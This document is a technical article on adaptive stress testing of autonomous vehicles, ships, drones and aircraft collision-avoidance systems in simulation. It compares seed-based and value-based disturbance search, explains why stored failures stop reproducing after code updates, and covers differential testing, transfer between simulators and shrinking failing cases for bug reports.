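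The paper's biggest omission is which algorithm each side used. It names only AdaStress 0.1.0, though Vatle's 2022 master's thesis, on which it builds, may identify them. In AdaStress, the available solvers depend on the type of simulation, so the two sides may have used different ones. If both used tree search, we should expect nearly equal counts, because tree search ignores the size of the values it draws. If the value side used soft actor-critic, the result would be much more surprising, because a learning solver with access to the state gained only 11%. The paper describes the value search as sampling from the declared distributions, which fits tree search better but doesn't rule out soft actor-critic.

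A count of failing episodes does not give the number of different faults. Vatle and colleagues distinguish side, bow-on and stern collisions but do not report how many of each the two searches found, so the search with 4,493 failures could have found fewer kinds than the one with 4,035.

### The argument from ease of use

Vatle and colleagues recommend seeds when the simulator is hard to understand or the tester has little domain knowledge, because the tester has to supply only a seed at each step. If a simulator already exposes its state and variables, they suggest considering values, which found slightly more failures. With seeds, the simulator's designer still has to provide the failure flag, the miss distance and the likelihood. Seeds therefore move work from the tester to the designer, which helps most when they are different people.

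This argument is sensible, but the study did not test it. The study reports no hours for either version, and the simulator's builders could change its code and designed it to test collision avoidance.

Other maritime simulators are harder to observe and control. In *Decreasing Risk in the Design of Large Coupled Systems*, Sadjina, Kyllingstad and Skjong discuss co-simulation, which links models from several suppliers into one simulation. They say that users can rarely see the full state, and that controlling all the random numbers is "at least challenging to implement in practice". If the battery model comes from one company and the autopilot from another, one seed may not control every random number generator. The ferry team's experience with seeds may not apply to such a simulator.

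### The crosswalk study

Much of the optimism about disturbance values comes from the older comparison, by Koren and colleagues. They compared tree search over seeds, with the simulator's state hidden, to deep reinforcement learning over disturbance values, with the state visible. The solver, state access and action type all differed between the two methods, so the study can't show how much the values contributed.

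The published results still reveal a lot. A score closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| | One pedestrian, near start | One pedestrian, far start | Two pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, simulator steps as published | 491 million | 1.85 million | 1.61 billion |
| Tree search, average steps per search | 4.91 million | 18,500 | 16.1 million |
| Deep reinforcement learning, simulator steps | 800,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
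| Tree search, score | −131 | −38 | −161 |
| Tree search, score without sensor noise | −71 | −15 | −104 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, score | −62 | −1.7 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search. This holds for two of their scenarios, but the published figure for the far-start scenario is 43%. They multiplied the average number of steps in a tree search by 100 to represent the number needed for confidence in the result, but describe no such adjustment for deep reinforcement learning. Without the multiplication, deep reinforcement learning used about 6 and 16 times fewer steps than tree search in those two scenarios, but 43 times as many in the far-start scenario.

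Even the corrected figures measure different things. Koren and colleagues counted the steps tree search took until a random continuation first hit a pedestrian, but for deep reinforcement learning they describe the steps needed to converge on a solution. This difference favours tree search, because a search can find its first collision long before it finds a likely one.

Sensor noise accounts for much of the difference in scores. Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search scores as if the noise had been zero, which removed 87% of the gap in the near-start scenario, 63% in the far-start one and 52% with two pedestrians. Tree search couldn't remove the noise without redrawing the pedestrian's movement, while deep reinforcement learning could push each noise value towards zero separately.

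The scoring formula penalized this leftover noise especially heavily. The penalty at each step is log(1 + M), where M is the disturbance's Mahalanobis distance from the mean, whereas a normal distribution would give a penalty of M²/2.

| Distance M | Cost in the study | Cost under a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 12.5 |

The study's formula penalizes small disturbances far too heavily and large ones far too lightly. It can rank a path with a few large disturbances above one with small disturbances at every step, even if the second path is much more likely under the stated model.

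The noise that tree search failed to remove was also fairly ordinary. If six values follow independent normal distributions, an average step lowers the score by about 1.2 points under the study's formula, or about 119 points over the simulation's limit of 100 steps. Tree search's score of −131 is therefore not far from what an unsteered run would get. Deep reinforcement learning scored −62 partly by making the sensor nearly perfect, which is unrealistic.

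The two-pedestrian scenario gives better evidence for choosing values. In the tree search, one seed fixed both pedestrians' movements, so the search could not improve one path without changing the other. In its result, the pedestrian whom the car does not hit speeds up sharply towards the far side of the road, which lowers the score for no benefit. When the search chose values instead, that pedestrian turns slightly and then walks steadily. Choosing values lets a search leave the irrelevant pedestrian alone, and this advantage should grow with the number of actors in the simulator.

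### Separating the action type from everything else

A team can find out which choice suits its simulator by changing one thing at a time. The team needs the seed and distribution interfaces, a tree search that accepts both action types, and a second solver that uses the environment values, such as the cross-entropy method or a recurrent network.

| Comparison | What changes | How to read a difference |
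|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo through the seed interface and through the value interface | The code that draws disturbances | The distributions do not match, or one interface has a bug |
| Tree search over seeds and over sampled values | The action type | Probably a fault in one version, since the solver ignores the size of the values |
| Tree search over values and a solver that uses them, both without state | The solver | The gain from learning which values work |
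| The second solver without state and with it | Access to the state | The gain from seeing the simulation |

The Monte Carlo comparison should come first because it takes little compute and can keep the team from misreading all the later results. A two-proportion test is valid here because random episodes are independent. If the ferry team had run 50,000 random episodes through each interface and found failure rates of 8.1% and 9.0%, it would have had strong evidence of a mismatch.

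The team also needs to define failure before the searches start. The first ferry searches mostly found vessels ramming a stationary ferry, so the researchers changed the definition to exclude such cases. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian in two of the three crosswalk scenarios. If the comparison only counts collisions, a solver that is good at finding unavoidable ones would score higher but teach the engineers very little.

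Every search should get the same number of simulator steps, including steps used for training and for replaying the start of a run. Giving each search the same number of episodes is less fair, because an episode that fails after 60 seconds uses 40% fewer steps than one that runs for 100. If the searches use simulators of different speeds, computing time is a better measure. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, tested simulators that took between 2 and 83 seconds per run, and gave the slower ones fewer runs so that each used the same amount of computing.

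### Repeating whole searches

Each repeat should start a new search with nothing learned from the last one. It needs a new seed for the solver's own random choices, separate from the seeds the solver passes to the simulator. If the team tests several starting situations, every method should get the same ones.

Studies commonly repeat each method ten times. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses ten repeats, and *Dynasto* (2026), another study of driving tests, uses at least ten. Both report statistical significance and an effect size, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) also advises, following earlier work by Arcuri and Briand. The effect size is needed to judge whether a difference matters, because with enough repeats even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

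The usual test is the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every search from one method with every search from the other and counts how often each method wins. It does not assume that the results follow a normal distribution. The share of comparisons that the first method wins, counting ties as half, is an effect size called Vargha–Delaney A₁₂. A value of 0.5 means that neither method tends to win.

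With three repeats per side, the test can't reach the 5% level even if one method wins all nine pairings, because the smallest possible p-value is 10%. With ten repeats, one method has to win at least 77 of the 100 pairings. If the team makes several comparisons, it should correct for them, which raises that number.

Detecting a smaller difference takes more repeated searches. Suppose the results of ferry searches with the same settings have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Detecting a true difference of 0.9 points with 80% probability would take about 20 searches per side, or two million episodes in total at 50,000 per search. The team could instead divide the original 50,000 episodes into ten searches of 5,000, but shorter searches have less time to adapt, so this makes sense only if the team would normally run searches of close to 5,000 episodes.

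### What to measure

The simplest measure is the number of simulator steps before the first failure. Some searches will find nothing, and the team should rank those last instead of dropping them. Otherwise a method that succeeds quickly in only two searches out of ten could look like the fastest. If 20,000 random runs produce no failures, the Monte Carlo failure rate is probably below 1.5 in 10,000, and that bound still gives a lower limit on how much the other methods gained.

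To compare likelihoods, the team should save the disturbance values from every failure and score them all with the same formula. The crosswalk study shows why the solver's own reward is a poor choice for this score. The comparison should include the best failure and the typical one, with random runs of the same length for reference.

To count distinct kinds of failure, the team needs a sorting rule written before it looks at the results. For the ferry, the rule could combine the type of collision with the other vessel's last manoeuvre. The person sorting the failures should not know which search found them. A larger set of failures usually contains more kinds, so the team should draw equal numbers from each method before counting.

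Parashar and colleagues measure the distances between pairs of failures instead of using categories. This works automatically, but two failures can be far apart in wind and speed and still come from the same bug. The reward also affects variety. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019), in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, added domain knowledge to the reward in a crosswalk test and found more varied failures than standard adaptive stress testing. If a team gives such a reward to only one method, it can't attribute the extra variety to that method's action type.

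The drifting drone shows how these measures can disagree. The table gives approximate expected results for 200,000 simulated steps per method, assuming the simulator can save its state. The cross-entropy method uses its first 4,000 runs to shift the gusts towards those that cause failure, and the remaining 16,000 to sample around them.

| Search | Expected failures | Average log-likelihood of failures |
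|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo sampling | 0.02 | −16.7 |
| Best of ten seeds per step | 1,140 | −15.5 |
| Best of ten sampled gusts per step | 1,140 | −15.5 |
| Cross-entropy method over values | 9,800 | −20.5 |

Seeds and sampled gusts give the same result, as expected from a solver that treats them alike. The cross-entropy method finds almost nine times as many failures, but a typical one is about 150 times less likely, and all of them are the same kind, a long push downwind. An engineer who looked only at the count would overestimate the benefit of setting values.

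Engineering hours are the hardest measure to compare fairly, because a team learns from building the first interface and finishes the second faster. It helps to record hours by task, such as writing distributions, exposing values, reporting likelihoods and fixing bugs. Tasks that both interfaces need, including the failure flag and the miss distance, should count equally towards each. If two engineers are available, they can each build both interfaces, in opposite orders.

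The hours of work can then be compared with computing costs. Suppose values take 40 more hours of work than seeds, at $100 an hour. That $4,000 would buy about 3,300 hours of simulation at the truck study's price of $1.20 per computer hour. If values find failures only 11% faster, as the ferry counts suggest at face value, running the seed search for 11% more episodes is almost certainly cheaper. The extra work is easier to justify if values reveal a kind of failure that the seed search still misses after those 3,300 hours.

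## Replaying and reusing the failures that were found

An engineer can replay a stored failure to debug it, rerun it after every update as a regression test, or use it to start the next search. How long it stays usable depends on what the team stored. Ten 32-bit seeds (40 bytes) are enough to reproduce a drone failure exactly, but only with the code that produced it.

### How an update breaks a stored seed

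Suppose a whole-run seed gives the drone gusts of 1.8, 0.9, 2.1, 1.4, 1.2, 1.9, 0.7, 2.3, 1.6 and 1.3 metres. They add up to 15.2 metres, so the run fails. A colleague then updates the simulator so that each run starts with a random battery level. The battery level now uses the first number in the stream, and each gust uses the number after the one it used before. The first gust is now 0.9 metres, the second is 2.1, and the tenth is a number that the old run never reached, say −0.4. The drone drifts 13.0 metres and passes, although its controller hasn't changed. A team that reruns its stored failures after every update could easily record this one as fixed.

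The failure still occurs only if the new tenth gust is at least 1.6 metres, which has a 5% chance. Per-step seeds would have avoided the problem, because the simulator draws the battery level before it uses the first seed. But they do worse than a whole-run seed if the update adds a draw before the gust in every step, because all ten gusts then change.

| Draw added by the update | Chance the failure survives, whole-run seed | Chance the failure survives, per-step seeds |
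|---|---|---|
| One, before the first step | 5% | 100% |
| One in every step, before the gust | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in a million |
| One in every step, after the gust | 1 in 3,000 | 100% |

A library update can have the same effect. NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, promised from 2008 that a seed would give the same numbers in every version. *NEP 19 — Random number generator policy* (Kern, 2018) ended that promise because keeping it blocked faster and more accurate algorithms. NumPy's newer generator can't reproduce the old normal draws (*What's New or Different*), so moving the drone simulator to it would change every gust. NumPy's *Compatibility policy* now guarantees the same numbers only for the same build, environment and machine.

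Giving each component its own random stream helps only if each component keeps the same stream number. In ns-3, a simulator for computer networks, every random variable has its own stream, and by default the streams are numbered in the order in which the variables are first used. ns-3's *Random Variables* warns that swapping one routing protocol for another can therefore change how the simulated devices move. In a thread started by Freitas (2025), *Randomness on different computers*, a script gave different results on different machines, probably because a feature enabled in only one of the builds shifted the stream numbers. ns-3 users can prevent this by assigning a fixed stream number to each variable, an option that a developer had requested in ns-3's *Bug 101* while debugging a routing protocol.

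### What a stored disturbance path survives

A stored list of gusts still works after all of these changes, because the simulator no longer draws the gusts. It stops working when the meaning of the values changes. For example, if an update reverses the axis, 1.5 metres downwind becomes 1.5 metres upwind.

A change of time step is harder to notice. If the drone simulator halves its time step, a run has twenty gusts with a standard deviation of 0.71 metres each. The most likely failure becomes twenty gusts of 0.75 metres, with the same drift and the same relative log-likelihood of −11.25. Using each old value twice would push the drone 30 metres and lower the relative log-likelihood to −45. Using each value twice would be correct if the stored values were accelerations, so the file has to record the units and the time step along with the numbers.

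A slight improvement to the system can also stop a disturbance path from causing a failure. Suppose a new controller cancels 10% of every gust. The stored path of ten 1.5-metre gusts now produces 13.5 metres of drift, and the test passes. The failure probability has dropped about 15-fold, to 6.8 in 100 million, but ten gusts of 1.67 metres would still make the drone fail. A short new search near the old path is worth running after a replay passes.

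### What to save with each failure

Saving the drawn values beside the seeds costs very little. The drone's ten gusts take 80 bytes, and a truck run with two noise values at each of 800 steps takes about 13 kilobytes. If logging slows the simulator down, the engineer can search without it and replay each failure once with logging turned on, before anyone changes the code. A useful record contains:

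- the seeds, and the drawn values with their names, units and time step
- the exact versions of the simulator, the system under test and every library
- the processor type, if traces differ between machines
- the full trace of the run, its miss distance and its log-likelihood

The logged values are useful even if the simulator accepts only seeds. When a seed that once caused a failure now passes, the engineer can compare the new gusts with the logged ones. If they already differ at the first step, the seed no longer reproduces the original conditions, so the pass is not evidence that the controller has been fixed.

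For exact reproduction, Kern recommends fixing the version of everything, possibly down to the operating system. Engineers can then still study the old failure in its original environment. But this doesn't help them test a new simulator version, because its code is different.

### Random numbers tied to events

Researchers who simulate epidemics have the same problem when they compare a population with and without a vaccine. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a placebo vaccine. The simulation still draws one extra random number per person to check whether the vaccine worked, which changes everyone's later infections and recoveries.

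Using separate streams for infection, births and so on limits the problem, but an extra draw still shifts every later draw in the same stream. Buffalo and colleagues instead recommend a counter-based generator, which calculates each random number directly from the seed and a label. For the drone, the label could be "gust, step 6". The battery level has a different label, so adding it doesn't change any gust, whatever order the code runs in. The speed is acceptable. Excluding the time to build the labels, one common counter-based generator is about half as fast as the standard Mersenne Twister, and another is about 5% faster.

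The engineer has to decide which events count as the same across runs. In a traffic simulation, a random braking decision could belong to a particular car or to whichever car is third in the queue. Both choices are reasonable, but they give different runs if an update changes the order of the cars. The cars' labels also have to be stable. If the simulator numbers cars as they appear, an extra car changes the number of every car that appears after it.

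A good test for any simulator is to add a placebo random draw to every step, ignore its result, and check that the trace stays the same.

### Comparing two systems on the same random numbers

Stable random numbers also make it cheaper to compare two versions of a system. If X and Y are the results of the two versions in the same run, the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

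Using the same disturbances usually makes the two results rise and fall together, which increases their covariance and reduces the variance of their difference. Statisticians call this method common random numbers.

Suppose an engineer tests the old and new drone controllers in a storm, with gusts that average 1.5 metres instead of zero. The old one fails in 50% of runs and the new one in 30%. The variance of the difference is 0.46 per pair of runs if each controller gets separate gusts and 0.16 if both get the same gusts, so using the same gusts reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of about 2.9. The new controller also never fails on gusts where the old one passes, which makes the result easy to explain.

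Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, measured the savings in three health models. They gave every decision its own stream of random numbers, restarted the streams in a fixed way at each time step, and made each simulated person use the same position in the stream every time. They compared this with the usual practice of starting both runs from the same seed and using one generator for everything.

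| Model | Smaller or more recent change | Larger or older change |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing deaths after childbirth | 38 times fewer runs (10% of mothers covered) | 3 times fewer (90% covered) |
| Vaccination against an infection | over 10 times fewer (5% covered) | about 20% fewer (90% covered) |
| HIV infections averted by circumcision | 24 times fewer (after 5 years) | 1.4 times fewer (after 50 years) |

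The savings shrink as the two simulated populations diverge. For controllers, this suggests that the method would help a lot when comparing a small patch with the previous version over a short run, but little when comparing two very different products. The method also requires changes throughout the model's code.

Reusing a seed without matching the events can be worse than using independent runs. Buffalo and colleagues point out that when the draws go to the wrong events, the covariance may become negative, which increases the variance.

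### Searching for cases where only one system fails

Random runs rarely produce a case where a new system fails and the old one doesn't. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, presents a method that searches for such cases directly. It runs two copies of the simulator, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS, and sends both the same seed at every step. The reward is high if the ACAS X simulation has a near mid-air collision and the TCAS simulation does not. Because the pair behaves like one larger simulator that accepts seeds, the tree search works without changes.

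The search ran 3,000 iterations from each of 2,700 starting situations, which took three hours per situation on one processor, and kept the ten best paths from each. The experiment was then repeated with the two systems swapped.

| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situations searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Paths returned | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Near mid-air collisions | 28 | 39 |
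| Starting situations that produced them | 10 | 22 |

The search found 39% more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X, which Lee and colleagues find reassuring because random simulation also shows ACAS X to be safer. The number of starting situations is better evidence than the number of paths, since the ten paths from one situation can be nearly identical. If the two systems were equally likely to fail in this way, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about 5% of the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence.

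The individual failures are more useful. In one, two aircraft were climbing and descending towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. It then strengthened its original advice, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advice and the aircraft passed safely. In another case, TCAS gave its first advice just as the aircraft crossed, then reversed it. They crossed twice more and nearly collided. ACAS X avoided this by acting slightly earlier.

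Maximizing the reward as printed doesn't quite lead to the most likely failure of this kind. When only the first system fails, the total is R_E + d₂ + log p₁ + log p₂, where d₂ is the miss distance in the second simulator. After finding a failure, the search can therefore still increase the total by moving the aircraft in the second simulator further apart. If d₂ is in feet, one extra foot adds as much to the total as making the path 2.7 times more likely. Capping d₂ at a safe distance would fix this.

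### Whether the two systems face the same disturbances

At first, the two simulators are in the same state, so the same seed gives the same pilot manoeuvres. Once one system issues advice that the other doesn't, the aircraft fly differently. The pilot model depends on the state, so the same random number may now produce a gentle turn in one simulator and a sharp one in the other. If the code skips a draw while a pilot is following advice, the two simulators use different random numbers for the rest of that step. The random numbers match again from the next seed, but the aircraft remain in different states.

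Some of this difference is fair, because real pilots also behave differently in different situations. But the search can exploit the rest. In random sampling, bad luck affects both systems equally, whereas a search over seeds can look for a seed that gives the first system bad luck and the second good luck.

Suppose an engineer compares two identical drone controllers, but the second simulator makes one extra random draw before each gust. The two drones then face unrelated gusts. The best-of-ten seed search, aimed at the second drone, makes it fail in 57% of attempts, while the first almost never fails. From these results, the engineer could wrongly conclude that the second controller is worse. If the search set the gusts directly, both drones would drift equally and the search would find no difference between them.

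A differential failure found with seeds therefore needs a second check. The engineer can return both simulators to the moment when the systems first acted differently, then run each about 60 times with fresh seeds. If the new system fails in half of its runs and the old one in 5%, the difference between the systems probably caused the failure. If both rates are near zero, the search found an unusual pair of random draws. The engineer can also replay the first simulator's logged manoeuvres in the second, as long as the pilots can still respond to the advice they receive.

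### Starting a search in an expensive simulator

Replaying the disturbance values can also reproduce a failure in a different simulator. Reusing a seed can do this only if both simulators share the code that draws the disturbances.

Replaying the same values in a different simulator often doesn't reproduce the failure. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) tested a pedestrian detector in two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Only 78 of the 229 safety violations found in PreScan (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 found in Pro-SiVIC (90%) recurred in PreScan. In the cases that didn't recur, the car and the pedestrian often no longer came close enough for the situation to be critical.

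Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, use the old failure as a guide for a new search. They find a collision in a cheap simulator and then apply the backward algorithm in the expensive one:

1. Start ten steps before the end of the stored path and train a policy to cause a collision from there.
2. When it succeeds, move the starting point back four steps and train again.
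3. If it reaches a limit on training without success, move back anyway. After five such moves in a row, reject the stored failure as a product of the cheap simulator.
4. Continue until the policy can cause a collision from the beginning of the run.

The early attempts are short, and the policy can depart from the stored path where the simulators differ. The test scenario was a car approaching a crosswalk, with four pairs of simulators.

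| What the cheap simulator leaves out | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, new search | Expensive steps, from stored failure | Expensive steps, also reusing the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.1 s (uses 0.5 s) | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Precision (rounds to one decimal) | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| Tracking of the pedestrian | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
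| Simulated lidar | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

Reusing the stored failure saved between 56% and 95% of the compute-intensive steps. The lighter steps also take compute, but even in the least favourable case, the pedestrian tracker, the method reduces total compute if a lighter step uses less than about 23% as much as a compute-intensive one. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so the savings could differ a lot on a repeat.

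Koren and colleagues also tried NVIDIA's DriveSim, where the search found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, a typical new search of 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours, but they didn't run one in DriveSim for comparison. The tested driver was still a simple academic model.

Reusing the trained policy was fastest when it worked, but in several other cases it found no failure while a new policy did. Koren and colleagues suspect that the old policy had become too predictable to explore. They recommend trying the old policy first and starting a new one if it fails. Their method can also miss failures that exist only in the slower simulator, because it stays close to the failures found in the faster one.

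If a team can run two simulators throughout the search, it can look for failures that occur in both. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* did this for three lane-keeping systems. On average, 70% of the failures recurred across simulators, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator.

### Reusing failures in new scenarios and versions

Warner and colleagues tested whether their trained AST policy would work in scenarios it was not trained on. They increased the truck's target cut-in distance by 5 metres in one scenario and reduced it by 5 metres in another, then ran the policy 100 times in each. All 200 runs ended in a collision. They report no random runs for the new scenarios, but 2,000 random runs of the original scenario produced no collisions, so the policy probably caused most of the collisions in the new ones.

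The three eigenfailures, one for each group of similar failures, also worked in every scenario tested, though the paper doesn't give the number. A fixed path is easier to put in a bug report than a neural network, and an engineer can plot it. A policy can adjust when the truck reacts differently, so it should work better when the scenario changes a lot.

The same approach can save work when the system under test changes. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) starts each search from what the search on the previous version learned. In four tasks, including driving scenarios, this showed potential to find failures with significantly fewer simulations.

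### Shrinking a failure for a bug report

A developer who receives hundreds of disturbance values can find out which ones matter to the failure by setting one step at a time to its most likely value, replaying the run, and keeping the change if the system still fails.

Suppose a search finds that the drone fails with gusts of −1.2, 0.8, −0.5, 3.4, 3.1, 0.3, 3.6, 2.9, −0.7 and 3.5 metres. Ten replays, one for each step, show that five of the gusts are not needed for the failure. The engineer can then weaken the other five together until the drone only just fails.

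| Path | Gusts left | Drift | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the search returned it | 10 | 15.2 m | −28.9 |
| Upwind gusts removed | 7 | 17.6 m | −27.8 |
| Two weak downwind gusts removed | 5 | 16.5 m | −27.4 |
| Remaining gusts weakened by 9% | 5 | 15.0 m | −22.7 |

The bug report can now describe five downwind gusts of about 3 metres. For a path with hundreds of steps, it is faster to remove half of the path at a time, then quarters, and test single steps only at the end. In the truck study, the noise that mattered most came just before the collision, so the early part of the path is a good place to start cutting.

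The shortest path usually isn't the most likely. Ten gusts of 1.5 metres score −11.25, far better than the five stronger gusts, so the team should keep the original search result for judging risk. The shortened path may also depend on calm conditions in the five steps the engineer cleared. If ordinary random gusts return there, the drone fails only about half the time. A few dozen runs with random values in those steps will give a realistic failure rate.

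None of this works with a whole-run seed, because changing it changes every gust. Per-step seeds let the engineer cut off the end of a run. No seed means "no wind", but about one in 13 gives a gust within 10 centimetres of zero, so the engineer could find a nearly calm replacement for each step. As in the search itself, this becomes impractical when one seed sets several values at a step.

A team that searches with seeds can still shrink its failing cases to simpler ones if it logs the drawn values and the simulator can read them back. The simulator can read them through a replacement random number function, as in a search over uniform numbers.
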